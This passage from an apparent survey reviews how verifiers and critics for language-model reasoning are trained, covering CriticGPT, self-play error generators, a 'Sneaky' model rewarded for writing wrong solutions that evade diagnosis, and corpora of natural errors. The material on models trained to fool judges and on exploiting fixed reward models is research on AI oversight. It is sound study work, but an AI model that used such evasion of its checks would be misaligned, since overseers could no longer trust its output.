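Without the search procedure, CriticGPT could be less comprehensive on natural bugs than ordinary ChatGPT, because it had learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the bugs people had inserted. McAleese and colleagues also point to its more cautious style and the smaller amount of compute used to train it. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had similar training resources, CriticGPT found more of the natural bugs and made fewer spurious claims, so training on inserted bugs did carry over to natural ones.

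Two further tests had mixed results. In the first, CriticGPT reviewed answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated flawless. In 24% of the cases where it reported a problem, a second contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors re-rated such answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. The second test used pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to hard programming-contest problems. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic did not significantly help contractors tell which solution was correct. This may be because the team had sampled many solutions to find the pairs and had spent much less compute on the critiques.

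The same paper gives some evidence that size matters even with suitable data. The team trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly, and performance improved smoothly with scale. This suggests that the contractors' edits left few obvious traces, and that the remaining signal was hard for a small model to use. However, the classifiers' performance was a poor predictor of the critics' performance. Critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time in the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong.

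McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted bugs differ considerably from natural ones and suggest training models to insert the bugs instead of paying people.

### Self-play critics

*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, a different team from xVerify's) follows this suggestion for mathematics by training a critic through self-play against an error generator. Both models start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The generator first learns to turn a correct step into a plausible mistake, using about 13,000 examples built from human-labelled pairs of right and wrong steps in PRM800K. The critic first learns from about 21,800 short critiques of steps from the same dataset.

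To check that an altered step is harmful, a solver model continues the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The pair is used only if the original step leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered step never does. The critic then judges the altered step. It receives +1 if it catches the error and −1 if it misses it, and the generator receives the opposite reward.

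This check avoids using another language model to judge the labels, but it tests whether a step ruins the final answer, not whether the step follows logically. A sound step can therefore count as an error if it leads the solver into a dead end. The check also misses every fallacy that still leads to the right answer, an important class of cases for a critic of logical errors. For example, the game would discard the corrupted cellar chain because the valve still closes as it should.

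Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested the critic on natural errors that people had marked. They simplified ProcessBench by showing the critic a solution up to a given step and asking whether that step was correct. They also used equal numbers of right and wrong steps. These changes mean the results are not comparable with the usual ProcessBench F1. The critic's score rose from 70.8% before the game to 76.8% after one round and 77.7% after two. A reasoning model of the same size, which had supplied the raw critiques for the initial training, scored 75.2%.

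They also give separate results for sound and flawed steps on PRM800K's test set and on DeltaBench, which contains long solutions by reasoning models. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Stage | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Before the game | 25.8 | 32.2 | 71.0 |
| PRM800K | Round 1 | 13.9 | 40.6 | 72.8 |
| PRM800K | Round 2 | 23.1 | 25.2 | 75.8 |
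| DeltaBench | Before the game | 36.0 | 54.1 | 54.9 |
| DeltaBench | Round 1 | 50.7 | 31.6 | 58.8 |
| DeltaBench | Round 2 | 47.2 | 31.8 | 60.5 |

On PRM800K, the first round of practice on hard errors reduced the critic's miss rate, but the critic also flagged many more sound steps. By the second round, most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. On DeltaBench, the final critic missed more errors than it had at the start, and its balanced accuracy rose only because it rejected fewer sound steps. The game therefore improved the critic's overall judgement without reliably making it better at catching errors.

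The baseline without adversarial data is the critic's starting version, which is the same size and learned from real model errors. However, the game also gave the critic about 13,000 more examples and a different kind of training, and the study has no control that applied the same reinforcement learning to ordinary errors. Some of the gain clearly depended on the training procedure, since in round 1 the critic reached 76.8% when trained on right and wrong critiques of the same step, compared with 75.0% without this pairing.

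The critic also improved more when the generator's errors were hard enough for it to miss fairly often. After round 1, the new critic missed the new generator's errors only 13.2% of the time. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues used this pair to produce the next batch of training data, the critic's ProcessBench score fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. They instead paired the new generator with the original critic, which missed its errors 32.5% of the time, and the final score rose to 77.7%. They suggest that the uneven pairing led to overfitting and taught the critic little. Wrong labels may also have contributed, since they make up a larger share of the accepted steps when real misses are rare, but the study did not test this.

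A further experiment trained the generator without the reality constraint, which treats altered steps that do no harm as failures. Without those examples, only 12.1% of the generator's steps ruined the solution, down from 21.5% before self-play. The original critic missed 19.6% of its real errors, slightly less than the 20.6% it missed from the untrained generator.

### Adversarially trained process reward models

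*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses Llama-3.1-8B for both the generator and the verifier, which is a process reward model. The generator receives +1 for a real error that the verifier accepts, 0 for one that it catches, and a penalty of −1 for a step that is still correct. The verifier receives +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. These rewards do not sum to a constant, so this is not strictly a min-max game, but the incentives are similar.

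Half of the reasoning steps used to train the verifier are correct steps from reference solutions. The other half are errors from current and earlier generators, so that the verifier can still detect old errors as it learns to detect new ones.

One example shows how the generator's errors changed during training. A die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all odd faces double, and if it is even, all even faces halve. The task is to find the chance of a 2 on the second roll. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later, it misread the rule and doubled every face. Near the end, it correctly worked out that the chance of a 2 is 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, then took the plain average and got 1/4. Its calculations were all correct, but it made an error of inference by treating odd and even first rolls as equally likely. An even first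 roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the right answer is 2/9.

A program labels each altered step by comparing it with the reference step. It checks symbolic and numerical equality, illegal operations, units and the conditions of theorems. It also requires an edit distance of at most 35% between the two steps, so the errors are as narrow as other small edits. The published rule is hard to interpret because it appears to label a step as an error only if every check finds a fault. Under this reading, the averaging error in the die problem would not be labelled, because it contains no illegal operation or wrong unit. This leaves some doubt about which steps the program labelled as errors.

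Most of the results measure how well the verifier guides another model to correct answers. Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest baseline, a verifier trained on searched solutions with the same 8-billion-parameter backbone. But their averages do not match the scores they list. For one solver, the two verifiers' printed averages differ by 12.6 points, although their scores differ by at most 6.4 points on any single benchmark. Unweighted averages of the listed scores give an overall gain of about 2.3 points. They also tested error detection directly on a subset of PRM800K's human-labelled natural errors. The adversarially trained verifier had the best precision and recall, so in that test at least, it did not find more errors just by flagging more steps.

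They also varied the size of each player. Solver accuracy was higher with an 8-billion-parameter verifier and a 13-billion-parameter generator than with the sizes reversed, and it was highest when both roles used the larger model. Using the larger model to generate errors thus helped more than using it to detect them. However, the 13-billion-parameter model was Llama 2, which is a generation older than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

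A limited generator may also leave gaps in what the verifier learns. The trained verifier repeatedly accepted solutions that applied theorems where their conditions did not hold. One solution used a test for alternating series on a series whose signs did not alternate with every term, and another applied Jensen's inequality to a function that was not concave over the whole range. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator seldom produced such errors, possibly because it was too small.

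### Hide and Seek

A generator can also keep producing one type of error that works and stop producing others. *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. A single Qwen3-4B model plays two roles under different prompts. "Sneaky" writes a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, and "Diagnosis" writes a report on what went wrong. A separate, fixed model then tries to repair the solution using the report.

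The rewards use the formula

R = max(main, 0.05) × (0.6 + 0.4 × secondary)

where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Sneaky's main goal is a wrong final answer, and its secondary goal is to make diagnosis and repair fail. If the format and length are right, a wrong answer earns about 0.6 when the other models catch and repair it, and nearly 1 when they fail. A correct answer earns at most 0.05. Diagnosis receives its main reward for recognising whether the answer is wrong and a secondary one if the repair succeeds. For each problem, Sneaky writes eight solutions, and Diagnosis trains on the one that earned Sneaky the most.

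To see whether the full game mattered, Zou and colleagues trained two other generators from the same backbone. They rewarded one only for wrong answers. In 31.9% of its solutions, the reasoning was correct and only the final answer had changed. They rewarded the other for deceiving a fixed 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. In 94.6% of its solutions, the reasoning contained an obvious mistake or revealed the error, because that reward model tended to give high scores to solutions that mentioned their own faults or went from right to wrong. With the full game, 92.6% of solutions had neither weakness. Five models then tried to diagnose and repair the solutions. On average, they failed on 27.4% of those from the generator rewarded only for wrong answers, 38.5% of those from the one trained against the fixed reward model, and 56.2% of those from the full game.

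This is good evidence that a generator needs an opponent that learns, because optimisation exploits the weaknesses of a fixed judge. The evidence about the verifier is weaker. Qwen3-4B's repair rate averaged 42.4% over three datasets with its own untrained diagnoses and 66.2% with the trained model's. Across the five models, the improvement ranged from 16.8 to 31.4 percentage points. But all the test errors came from the trained generator rather than occurring naturally, and the other diagnosticians had no special training. There was also no baseline trained on ordinary errors.

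The model also has the reference answer when it writes its diagnosis, so it can decide whether the solution is wrong by matching answers. Explaining the fault is harder. A diagnosis that hints at the right answer could also make repair easier without locating the error well. GPT-4o directly compared the trained model's diagnoses with those of the untrained Qwen3-4B on 94 problems. It preferred the trained model's diagnosis 22 times and the untrained model's 4 times, and called the other 68 pairs a tie.

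### Choosing which failures to train on

Another way to avoid repetition is to sort the errors into groups and learn which groups help. *Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) does this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The task resembles checking a single step of an argument. The paper's main verifier is RoBERTa-base, a classifier with 125 million parameters.

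A large language model writes sentences intended to have a known relation to a given premise. The system keeps those that the classifier gets wrong and then asks three other models to confirm the intended label. All three must agree. It groups the surviving errors by similarity, and a contextual bandit, a learning method that picks actions from a description of the current situation, chooses which groups to use. After each round of training, the bandit receives the reward

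reward = gain on hard cases − β₁ × loss on ordinary cases − β₂ × amount of data used

where β₁ and β₂ set the weight of each cost. The classifier also trains on original examples alongside the new ones, because training only on its failures could make it forget the ordinary cases.

On SNLI, a standard test for this task, accuracy rose from 88.48% to 92.60%. Training on about 685,000 synthetic examples that did not target the classifier's weaknesses gave 89.42%. A control that used the same generation process but did not limit the data to the classifier's errors scored 89.15%, so selecting for failures accounted for most of the improvement. Choosing groups at random gave 89.70%, which suggests that some failures are much more useful than others.

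Stricter label checking also improved accuracy, even though it left fewer examples. With one judge, the system kept 16,147 examples and the classifier reached 91.02%. Requiring three judges to agree reduced the set to 6,438 examples but raised accuracy to 92.13%. This gain makes sense if the search for failures also collects wrong labels. However, unanimous agreement cannot remove mistakes that all three judges share, and it may discard the hardest valid examples.

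Kazoom and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-large, a classifier about three times as large, once on selected failures and once on ordinary paraphrases, so the results cover all four combinations of model size and training data. The scores are accuracies in per cent.

| Classifier | Training data | SNLI | Adversarial NLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | Paraphrases | 90.72 | 78.12 | 68.42 |
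| RoBERTa-base | Selected failures | 92.60 | 80.95 | 71.99 |
| RoBERTa-large | Paraphrases | 91.12 | 78.94 | 70.33 |
| RoBERTa-large | Selected failures | 93.21 | 81.62 | 72.86 |

Replacing paraphrases with selected failures added an average of 2.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the test, while using the larger classifier added 0.5 to 1.4. The small classifier with selected failures beat the large one with paraphrases on all three tests, but the large one did better when both had selected failures. These results suggest that better data can matter more than model size, although size also helped.

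The comparison covers a modest increase in size, and both models are tiny by current standards. The paraphrase baseline is also uncertain, because another table in the same paper lists 84.73%, not 90.72%, for RoBERTa-base on SNLI with paraphrases. People wrote the sentence pairs in the tests, including some meant to defeat a model, so none contains an error that a language model made while reasoning.

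### Real errors that are still unrealistic

An error can be hard to detect and correctly labelled, yet unlike anything a model would produce in ordinary use. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) found this problem in a game where one model both breaks programs and repairs them. A bug counts only if the program runs and fails at least one unit test, which makes the labels fairly reliable. But the generator drifted towards unrealistic bugs, which the paper remedied by tying it to a set of reference bugs.

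Keeping old and new errors in balance addresses a different problem. Juneja and colleagues penalised their generator for moving too far from its original behaviour and rewarded it for variety. Removing the variety reward lowered average solver accuracy on three benchmarks from 85.2% to 80.9%. They also prove that, under their assumptions, the penalty keeps the probability of every possible output above zero. This is a weak guarantee, since some outputs may still almost never occur.

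Making bugs hard for the learner is not enough either, because the hardest bugs may be ones that no model can repair. *SWE-growth* (2026), which trains software-repair models, therefore looks for bugs that a stronger teacher can fix and the student often cannot. In one project, training the bug generator raised the teacher's success from one in four attempts to all four, while the student succeeded in two of four. This is only one example. Like similar recent methods, *SWE-growth* also trains a model to repair errors rather than judge them. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026), for instance, trains a model to recover from corrupted reasoning and reach the right answer.

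A verifier may also benefit from fresh errors without adversarial training. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a generator and a verifier improve cooperatively. When the verifier stayed fixed, its error rate rose as the generator became better at solving problems. Updating both models lowered that error rate. Some of the benefit of adversarial training may therefore come simply from keeping the verifier's data up to date with the model it checks.

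## Collecting errors that models make unprompted

A generator rewarded for fooling a verifier can drift towards mistakes that no model would make in ordinary use. Errors that models make unprompted avoid this problem, because they are the kind of mistake a verifier has to catch in practice. But they come without labels, so someone has to read a model's ordinary answers to find them.

### How researchers build a natural corpus

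*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a typical case, takes its problems from four public mathematics datasets, ranging from the school exercises of GSM8K to the Olympiad questions of Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote solutions. Some split their work into many tiny steps and others into long paragraphs, so another model redivided the text to make each step a complete piece of reasoning.

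The team then compared final answers with the official ones to find likely errors, and chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers. A solution with a wrong answer must contain an error somewhere. Solutions with right answers provide the sound examples, though some contain errors that this comparison misses.

Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics searched each solution for its earliest wrong step. They hesitated when they did not know how to solve the problem themselves, so the team gave them reference solutions. Three annotators read each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more read it. The team kept a solution only if three annotators gave the same verdict, and discarded about 30% of the solutions.

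This rule makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes errors that experts disagree about, which probably include many of the subtle ones. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three readers agreed on only 47.8%, compared with 95.9% of the sound GSM8K solutions. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) instead puts disputed cases into a separate set. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test of logical and scientific reasoning, annotators saw one another's conflicting labels and reasons before the builders settled on a majority verdict.

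How builders find candidate errors also affects which ones they get. For example, CriticGPT's natural bugs were easier to spot because people had already caught them.

### What makes natural errors expensive

Good models make few errors, so annotators have to read many sound answers to find a flawed one. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected answers that models wrote from supplied documents. About 14% of GPT-4's answers contained a hallucination, compared with 66% of the much smaller Mistral-7B's. At GPT-4's rate, finding 1,000 flawed answers would mean labelling about 7,300. Wrong steps can be even rarer in solutions that reach the right answer. In ProcessBench, 7 of 200 such solutions to GSM8K problems contained a wrong step, although 259 of 500 did for Omni-MATH.

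Models make more errors on harder tasks. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) uses three tasks designed to make strong models fail often. The models had to write mathematics problems that met several requirements, check every detail of a claim against evidence, and decide whether a question contained a factual mistake. GPT-4 made errors in about 62% of its answers and Llama 2 70B in about 80%. The errors in the resulting dataset, ReaLMistake, are semi-natural because the models made them unprompted, but on tasks designed to elicit them.

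Flawed answers also tend to contain more than one error. In RAGTruth they had an average of 1.9 marked passages. Separate errors are harder to distinguish in a chain of reasoning, because later steps build on earlier ones. If a model finds x = 2 when x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be correct but start from the wrong value. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by labelling only the first error. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) follow contest graders and mark every step that depends on an earlier mistake as wrong. By this standard, 42% of the steps in their corpus are wrong, though many may contain no new mistake.

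The largest cost is expert readers. Niu and colleagues could hire people with degrees in English or communications for $25 an hour, because the task was to compare an answer with a source. Kamoi and colleagues relied on 14 faculty members and graduate students, who spent about six minutes on each answer. Hard2Verify took more than 500 hours for 200 solutions to recent competition problems, or over two and a half hours each.

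Despite this care, some labels were wrong. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, rechecked Hard2Verify and found that 5 of the 42 solutions labelled as sound were flawed. One was about a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The solution claimed that every cut must run all the way across, because a cut that stopped partway would create a corner shared by three pieces. But suppose one wide piece fills the top half of a square and two pieces sit side by side below it. The cut between the lower pieces stops at the underside of the top one. That point is a corner of both lower pieces, but it lies in the middle of the top piece's side, so no three pieces share a corner. The claim is plausible but doesn't follow, and the rest of the proof depends on it. On a small test, a few label errors like this can change which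 verifier scores highest.

Automatic labels are much cheaper than human ones. Math-Shepherd, for example, rates a step by how often solutions that continue from it reach the right answer. In Pisano and Navigli's experiments, the same backbone scored half as high on ProcessBench after training on these labels as after training on the human labels of PRM800K. This 30-point gap at a fixed model size is strong evidence that data matters, although the two training sets also contain different solutions, so the labels may not account for all of it. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports a very low ProcessBench score for a model trained on automatic labels.

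### What the corpora contain

Most of these corpora cover mathematics or answers based on documents. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range, with datasets on medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban.

| Corpus | Size | Models that wrote the answers | Labelling | Information on logical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 17,790 answers, 43% flawed | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2, Mistral-7B | Two annotators, and a third review if they differed considerably | No separate class |
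| ReaLMistake | 900 answers, 72% flawed | GPT-4, Llama 2 70B | One expert, with a second checking | Reasoning errors in 39% of answers |
| ProcessBench | 3,400 solutions, 65% flawed | Twelve Qwen and Llama models | Agreement of three experts out of at most five | First error marked, but not its type |
| FindTheFlaws | About 2,650 solutions and arguments | Various language models, with some flawed solutions by experts | Experts in each subject | Location or description of the error |
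| Hard2Verify | 200 solutions with 1,860 steps, 79% of solutions flawed | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | Mathematicians, with three rounds of review | Every step marked, but not the type of error |

Only some of the errors in FindTheFlaws are ones that models made unprompted. Experts wrote the flawed solutions to its graduate-level science questions. Recchia and colleagues prompted models to introduce other flaws, which experts then reviewed and sometimes rewrote. The collection also focuses on errors serious enough to produce a wrong conclusion, so it provides little evidence about right answers reached by bad reasoning.

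ReaLMistake is the only one of the five that directly counts reasoning errors. They appear in 22–26% of GPT-4's answers, depending on the task, and in 48–57% of Llama 2's. Overall, a little over half of the flawed answers contain a reasoning error. The categories overlap, since an answer can contain a reasoning error and also fail to follow an instruction. Both models are now old, so the mix of errors may differ for current ones.

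Zheng and colleagues did not record error types because they considered the classification intractable. Other work shows how much the share of errors that count as logical depends on definitions. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts errors in mathematical answers into four main classes, with 582 labels. Of these, 230 (40%) are "logical and reasoning errors", but only 57 (10%) are in the narrower subclass of incorrect logical implications, which is closest to a step that does not follow. Many of the rest concern misread questions or faulty algebra. *ProJudge* (2025), a corpus of solutions to problems that can include images, also separates reasoning errors from errors of knowledge, calculation and interpretation.

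A corpus of unprompted errors therefore reflects the weaknesses of the models that produced them. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, the most common errors involve reporting sounds that are not there. The benchmark keeps this imbalance because it shows how the models really fail. This makes sense for a test, but training on such a corpus would give a verifier few examples of bad logic.

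Some models' errors are also harder to detect than others'. Pandit and colleagues used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both to write solutions and to check them. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest solver, and all three models caught its errors most easily. Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest to catch overall. In one solution, Gemini proved that an equality held at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere, and a verifier with 36 billion parameters accepted the step.

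### Whether hallucination corpora can teach logic

RAGTruth is far larger than the reasoning corpora, with 15,090 training examples and 2,700 test examples according to *LUMINA* (2025). It is still used as a benchmark, for example in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). If it contained enough logical errors, developers could avoid much of the cost of expert labelling.

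Niu and colleagues' annotators marked four types of passages. An evident conflict directly contradicts the source. For example, an answer gives weeks 20 to 32 as the time for the best ultrasound pictures, but the source gives weeks 24 to 30. A subtle conflict changes the source's meaning, for instance by using a stronger word. Evident baseless information is an invented detail, and subtle baseless information is an inference or opinion that goes beyond the source.

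None of these types is specific to logical errors. A conclusion that does not follow from the source would probably count as subtle baseless information, but so would a harmless remark about a restaurant's atmosphere. A true statement also counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't support it, although an extra tag identifies such cases. An answer can also contradict the source just because the model copied a number wrongly.

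The tasks also required little argument. The models had to answer everyday questions from three short passages, describe a business from a table of its features, or summarise a news story. More than half of the flawed answers came from the business descriptions, where models often mishandled opening times and attributes. Some treated an empty field as "no" and wrote that a restaurant lacked a service when the table had no information about it. This is an inference error, but a narrow one that a verifier could learn to catch with a rule about empty fields.

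The main obstacle may be a lack of labels for logical errors rather than a lack of examples. RAGTruth has 14,289 marked passages, so even if only one in twenty were a logical error, there would be about 700, but nobody has marked which ones they are. A verifier trained on the whole corpus can score well by comparing names, numbers and claims with the source, with little need to check whether a conclusion follows.

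On the available evidence, RAGTruth is suitable for training a verifier to recognise unsupported content, but there is little reason to expect this training to teach it logic as well. Such training could plausibly help with contradictions, since checking a step against earlier steps resembles checking a claim against a source. It is less likely to help with a step like "the rod conducts electricity, so it is made of metal", where every word may match the source and the only fault is the direction of the inference.

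### Right answers from flawed reasoning

Solutions with correct answers should be a good place to look for logical errors, because a verifier cannot reject them by checking the result. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) studied these solutions using 10,734 reasoning traces from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The models answered school mathematics problems, science questions and questions that required combining facts from several articles. They did so under four conditions: an ordinary prompt, helpful source text, a request to criticise their own reasoning, and a request to verify each step.

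Advani reports that, on average, 50.2% of Mistral's correct answers and 69.3% of Qwen's rested on flawed reasoning, with the third model in between. In one example, a model works out 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2, and then gives the result as 12. The answer is right, although both steps are wrong.

The labels behind these figures came from three language models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash), not from experts. The models scored every step as 1 for correct, 0.5 for partly flawed or 0 for wrong, and a majority vote decided the final score. Advani then averaged the scores over each trace and labelled the trace flawed if the average was below 0.8. On a sample of 500 steps, the models' agreement was 0.657, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is fairly good, but models that agree may still share the same mistakes.

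The threshold also makes the label depend on the trace's length. One completely wrong step in a four-step trace gives an average of 0.75, so the trace counts as flawed. In a six-step trace, the average is 0.83, and the trace counts as sound despite the invalid step. A two-step trace, however, fails if one step is only partly flawed.

The results also differ sharply from those of ProcessBench, although both studies used GSM8K and included Qwen and Llama models. In ProcessBench, human experts found wrong steps in 3.5% of correct GSM8K answers, while Advani's judges rated 44–63% of correct GSM8K answers as flawed, depending on the model. The studies used different prompts and selected solutions differently. Zheng and colleagues also discarded disputed cases, but these made up only about 30% of all solutions, so discarding them could hardly explain such a large gap on its own. Advani's judges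 were probably too strict, and the 50–69% figure should not be taken as a reliable estimate of hidden errors.

Few of the flaws were logical errors in the narrow sense. Advani sorted 1,000 flawed steps by hand and found that, with the ordinary prompt, 60.3% were errors in calculating or in applying a number or fact, 25.2% were hallucinations, and 14.3% were invalid inferences.

Advani also trained a very small verifier on the traces. A sentence encoder turned the text into 384 numbers, and a classifier with about 300,000 parameters combined these with seven simple measurements, such as the number of steps. The classifier learned from 80% of the traces and reached an average F1 of 0.86 on the rest, with a miss rate of 13%.

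The test labels came from the same three judges as the training labels, so the F1 score measures how well the classifier predicts their verdicts. It can do this partly from clues such as the trace's length, which affects the labels directly, or which model wrote it, since the rate of flawed traces varied between models. Questions also recurred across models and prompts, and Advani does not report keeping all the traces for one question on the same side of the split. The experiment shows that a small classifier can imitate the judges with little compute. To show that it detects logical errors, Advani would need to test it on steps that experts had labelled.

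### Training on graded proofs

Nie and colleagues trained a verifier on natural errors with more reliable labels. They assume that experts will read whatever the verifier accepts, and that sound proofs are rare and valuable. Their aim is therefore to minimise the miss rate while keeping the false-alarm rate below a fixed limit. If p is the share of proofs that are sound, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, the number of proofs an expert reads for each sound one is

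1 + (1 − p)m / (p(1 − f))

If one proof in ten is sound and the verifier rejects 5% of the sound ones, lowering its miss rate from 30% to 10% reduces the number of proofs the expert reads for each sound one from 3.8 to 1.9.

The system, called OSVerify, divides the work between a proposer and a validator. The proposer looks for possible errors in the whole proof, then in each half, and usually in each quarter. It tries to find as many potential errors as it can, many of which turn out to be harmless or imaginary. The validator receives the problem, the full proof and one proposed error. It decides whether the error is substantial, minor or not real, and repeats this judgement 16 times. The proof's score is the highest share of "substantial" votes that any proposed error receives, and the system rejects the proof if this score reaches a threshold.

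Nie and colleagues trained only the validator, using Putnam competition problems and three collections of graded proofs. They labeled every proposed error in a sound proof as insubstantial. For a flawed proof, the grade does not show which proposed error is real, so the untrained validator voted five times on each one with access to the reference solution. The team kept a proposed error as a positive example if the validator judged it substantial at least three times, and discarded the others. They also removed examples that the untrained validator always judged correctly, which left 1,687 examples, including 784 real errors. They then trained the validator with reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct verdict.

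The figures below show the percentage of flawed proofs that each version rejected while rejecting at most 5% of sound proofs. FirstProof-Eval contains proofs for research-level problems. All versions used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

| Version | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on the whole proof | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| Proposer with untrained validator | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
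| Proposer with validator trained on unchecked labels | 84.8 | 82.6 | 60.0 |
| Proposer with validator trained on checked labels | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

Dividing the work improved results on all three tests without any training. Training then added 19.2 points on Putnam100 and 4.3 on FirstProof-Eval, but lowered the result on Hard2Verify by 1.5. Nie and colleagues explain that the untrained validator had already reached the limit set by the proposer on Hard2Verify. Even a better validator cannot confirm a real error that the proposer doesn't find.

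The last two rows use the same model and differ in only one part of data construction. Checking whether each proposed error was real, instead of assuming that every error proposed for a flawed proof was, produced modest gains of 4.8, 0.6 and 2.3 points on the three tests.

The large gain on Putnam100 may partly reflect a difference in style between sound and flawed proofs. All of the sound proofs in Putnam100 are official solutions, while language models wrote all of the flawed ones. Putnam problems also supplied 62% of the training examples. If the solutions in those examples came from the same kinds of sources, the validator could have learned to trust the style of official solutions. On Hard2Verify, where models wrote both the sound and the flawed solutions, this clue was missing and training brought no gain. Nie and colleagues do not report a test that separates the effect of style from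 better judgement of errors.

The tests are also small. With 50 sound proofs in Putnam100, 37 in Hard2Verify and 35 in FirstProof-Eval, the 5% limit allows two false alarms on the first and one on each of the others. The team chose the thresholds on the same test sets, so one unusual proof can shift a result considerably. The gain on FirstProof-Eval is two or three more flawed proofs caught out of 59, and the loss on Hard2Verify is two or three fewer out of 163.

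Nie and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b because the problems were hard for it, but at about 120 billion parameters it is not a small model. Their results show that natural errors with good labels can improve a large verifier on some tests. They did not train a smaller validator, so their results don't show whether a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters would benefit in the same way.

The team used still stronger models to check current research. With these models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed, and human experts confirmed them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), by team member Liu, also describes an error that OSVerify found in a number-theory paper after twelve rounds of review by other AI systems had missed it. Collecting confirmed mistakes like these could produce new natural corpora with less expert time, but these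 would contain only errors that large models can already find.

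## Whether training on constructed errors carries over to natural errors

Confirmed natural errors are so expensive that many developers train verifiers on constructed ones and hope that the ability carries over. Whether it does depends partly on simple arithmetic. A verifier's overall miss rate M is the sum, over all types of error, of each type's frequency times its miss rate:

M = f₁m₁ + f₂m₂ + … + fₙmₙ

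Here fᵢ is the share of errors of type i, and mᵢ is the verifier's miss rate on that type. Suppose a verifier misses 10% of arithmetic slips and 60% of invalid inferences (these numbers are invented). If the errors injected into a test set are 90% slips and 10% invalid inferences, the verifier misses 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15% of them. If a model's natural errors are 30% slips and 70% invalid inferences, the same verifier misses 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 60% = 45% of them.

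The mix also affects which improvements look worthwhile, so a developer who relied on the injected test would choose the wrong one. Reducing the miss rate on slips from 10% to 5% would lower the overall miss rate by 4.5 points on the injected test and 1.5 on the natural errors. Reducing the miss rate on invalid inferences from 60% to 50% would lower it by 1 point on the injected test and 7 on the natural errors.

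Natural errors can differ from injected ones both in how often each type occurs and in how often the verifier misses it. A developer can correct for the first difference by counting the natural errors of each type and reweighting the injected results, but this doesn't correct for changes in the miss rates. An inserted invalid inference may be easier to spot than one that a model produced while solving a problem. Some natural types may be absent from the injected set, so their miss rates are unknown. The false-alarm rate can also change, because it depends on the sound answers, which may differ between a test set and ordinary use.

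### Errors that editing does not produce

*Fact over Fiction* (Obeysekara and Jayatilleke, 2026) attributes to Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2023) the argument that artificial hallucinations in machine translation differ in kind from real ones. The 2023 study sorted real hallucinations into three groups: oscillatory translations, which repeat themselves; strongly detached translations, which have lost part of their connection to the source; and fully detached translations, which have lost all of it. A model can produce a fluent English sentence while largely ignoring the source, whereas an injected error usually changes a name, a number or a word in a good translation. If the argument is right, training a verifier on more of these injected errors would do little to prepare it for detached translations.

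Obeysekara and Jayatilleke had to rely on synthetic errors because nobody had labelled hallucinations in translations from Sinhala to English. They corrupted correct English sentences in five ways, such as swapping the subject and object or replacing a word with its opposite. In one method, a model rewrote the sentence with high randomness to imitate translations detached from the source. Since all five methods started from English, the data may lack errors that come from misreading Sinhala.

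Their detector, a small classifier that reads both sentences, scored 0.970 on synthetic test data. The score is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen flawed sentence as riskier than a sound one, so 0.5 is chance. When they removed the Sinhala source at test time, the score fell to 0.507, which shows that the detector used the source. But a version trained without the source still scored 0.850, so the corruptions had left strong clues in the English alone.

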